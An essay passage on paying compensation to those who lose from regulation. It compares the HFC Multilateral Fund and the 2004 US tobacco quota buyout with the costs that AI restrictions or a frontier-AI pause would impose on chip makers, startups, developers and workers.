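Countries have since agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. But the fund that helps developing countries has shrunk. In 2023, governments agreed on a record three-year budget of just under $1 billion, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029 (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)). In November 2026, governments approved $695 million, only $360 million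 of it new. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but many delegates thought it was too little, as EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports. Most of the countries affected had already accepted their obligations.

American tobacco growers got a firmer promise. Since the 1930s, the US government had kept tobacco prices high by limiting how much each farm could sell. Growers needed a quota, and many rented one. In 2004, Congress abolished the quotas and paid owners $7 and growers $3 per pound of quota, in ten yearly instalments. A farmer who owned and grew a 10,000-pound quota received $100,000. The buyout cost about $10 billion, funded by a levy on manufacturers and importers of tobacco products. Recipients could sell their future instalments for a lump sum, so they didn't have to rely on later Congresses to keep paying.

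The number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007. The tobacco buyout paid owners and growers as promised, but hired farm workers got nothing. Many of its supporters had also wanted new health rules. The Senate voted to combine the buyout with giving the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate tobacco, but the final law left that power out, and Congress didn't grant it until 2009. Anyone who offers losers money in return for a safety rule should put both in the same law.

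### Which AI losers resemble them

Quota owners were easy to compensate because official records showed how much quota each of them had. A few losses from AI restrictions are similarly clear, such as Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and parts. A company whose approved data centre becomes illegal could show its permits and construction bills.

Some other groups are more like the refrigerator makers that the Multilateral Fund helped. A startup that has to replace a banned open-weight model can buy a substitute and show what the change costs. Malaysian data-centre operators could get help finding new customers, but the United States would have to be willing to pay for losses abroad.

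Frontier developers and their investors are much harder to compensate. In a long pause, they would mostly lose future growth, which nobody can measure reliably. McCluskey forecasts a $20 trillion fall in share prices, about 4,000 times what the Multilateral Fund received in 34 years. Refrigerator makers could also switch to a different chemical and keep selling refrigerators, while a strict pause would leave developers with no other way to build a more capable model. Offering to pay developers to stop could even attract new ones, unless the offer excluded anyone who started after a certain date.

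Workers who would have built chips or data centres are also hard to identify, because many of them haven't been hired yet. Retraining open to anyone in those trades would reach more of them than payments limited to people who can prove they lost a job. Money can't compensate patients who would die waiting for a drug, so exempting medical AI from a pause would help them more.
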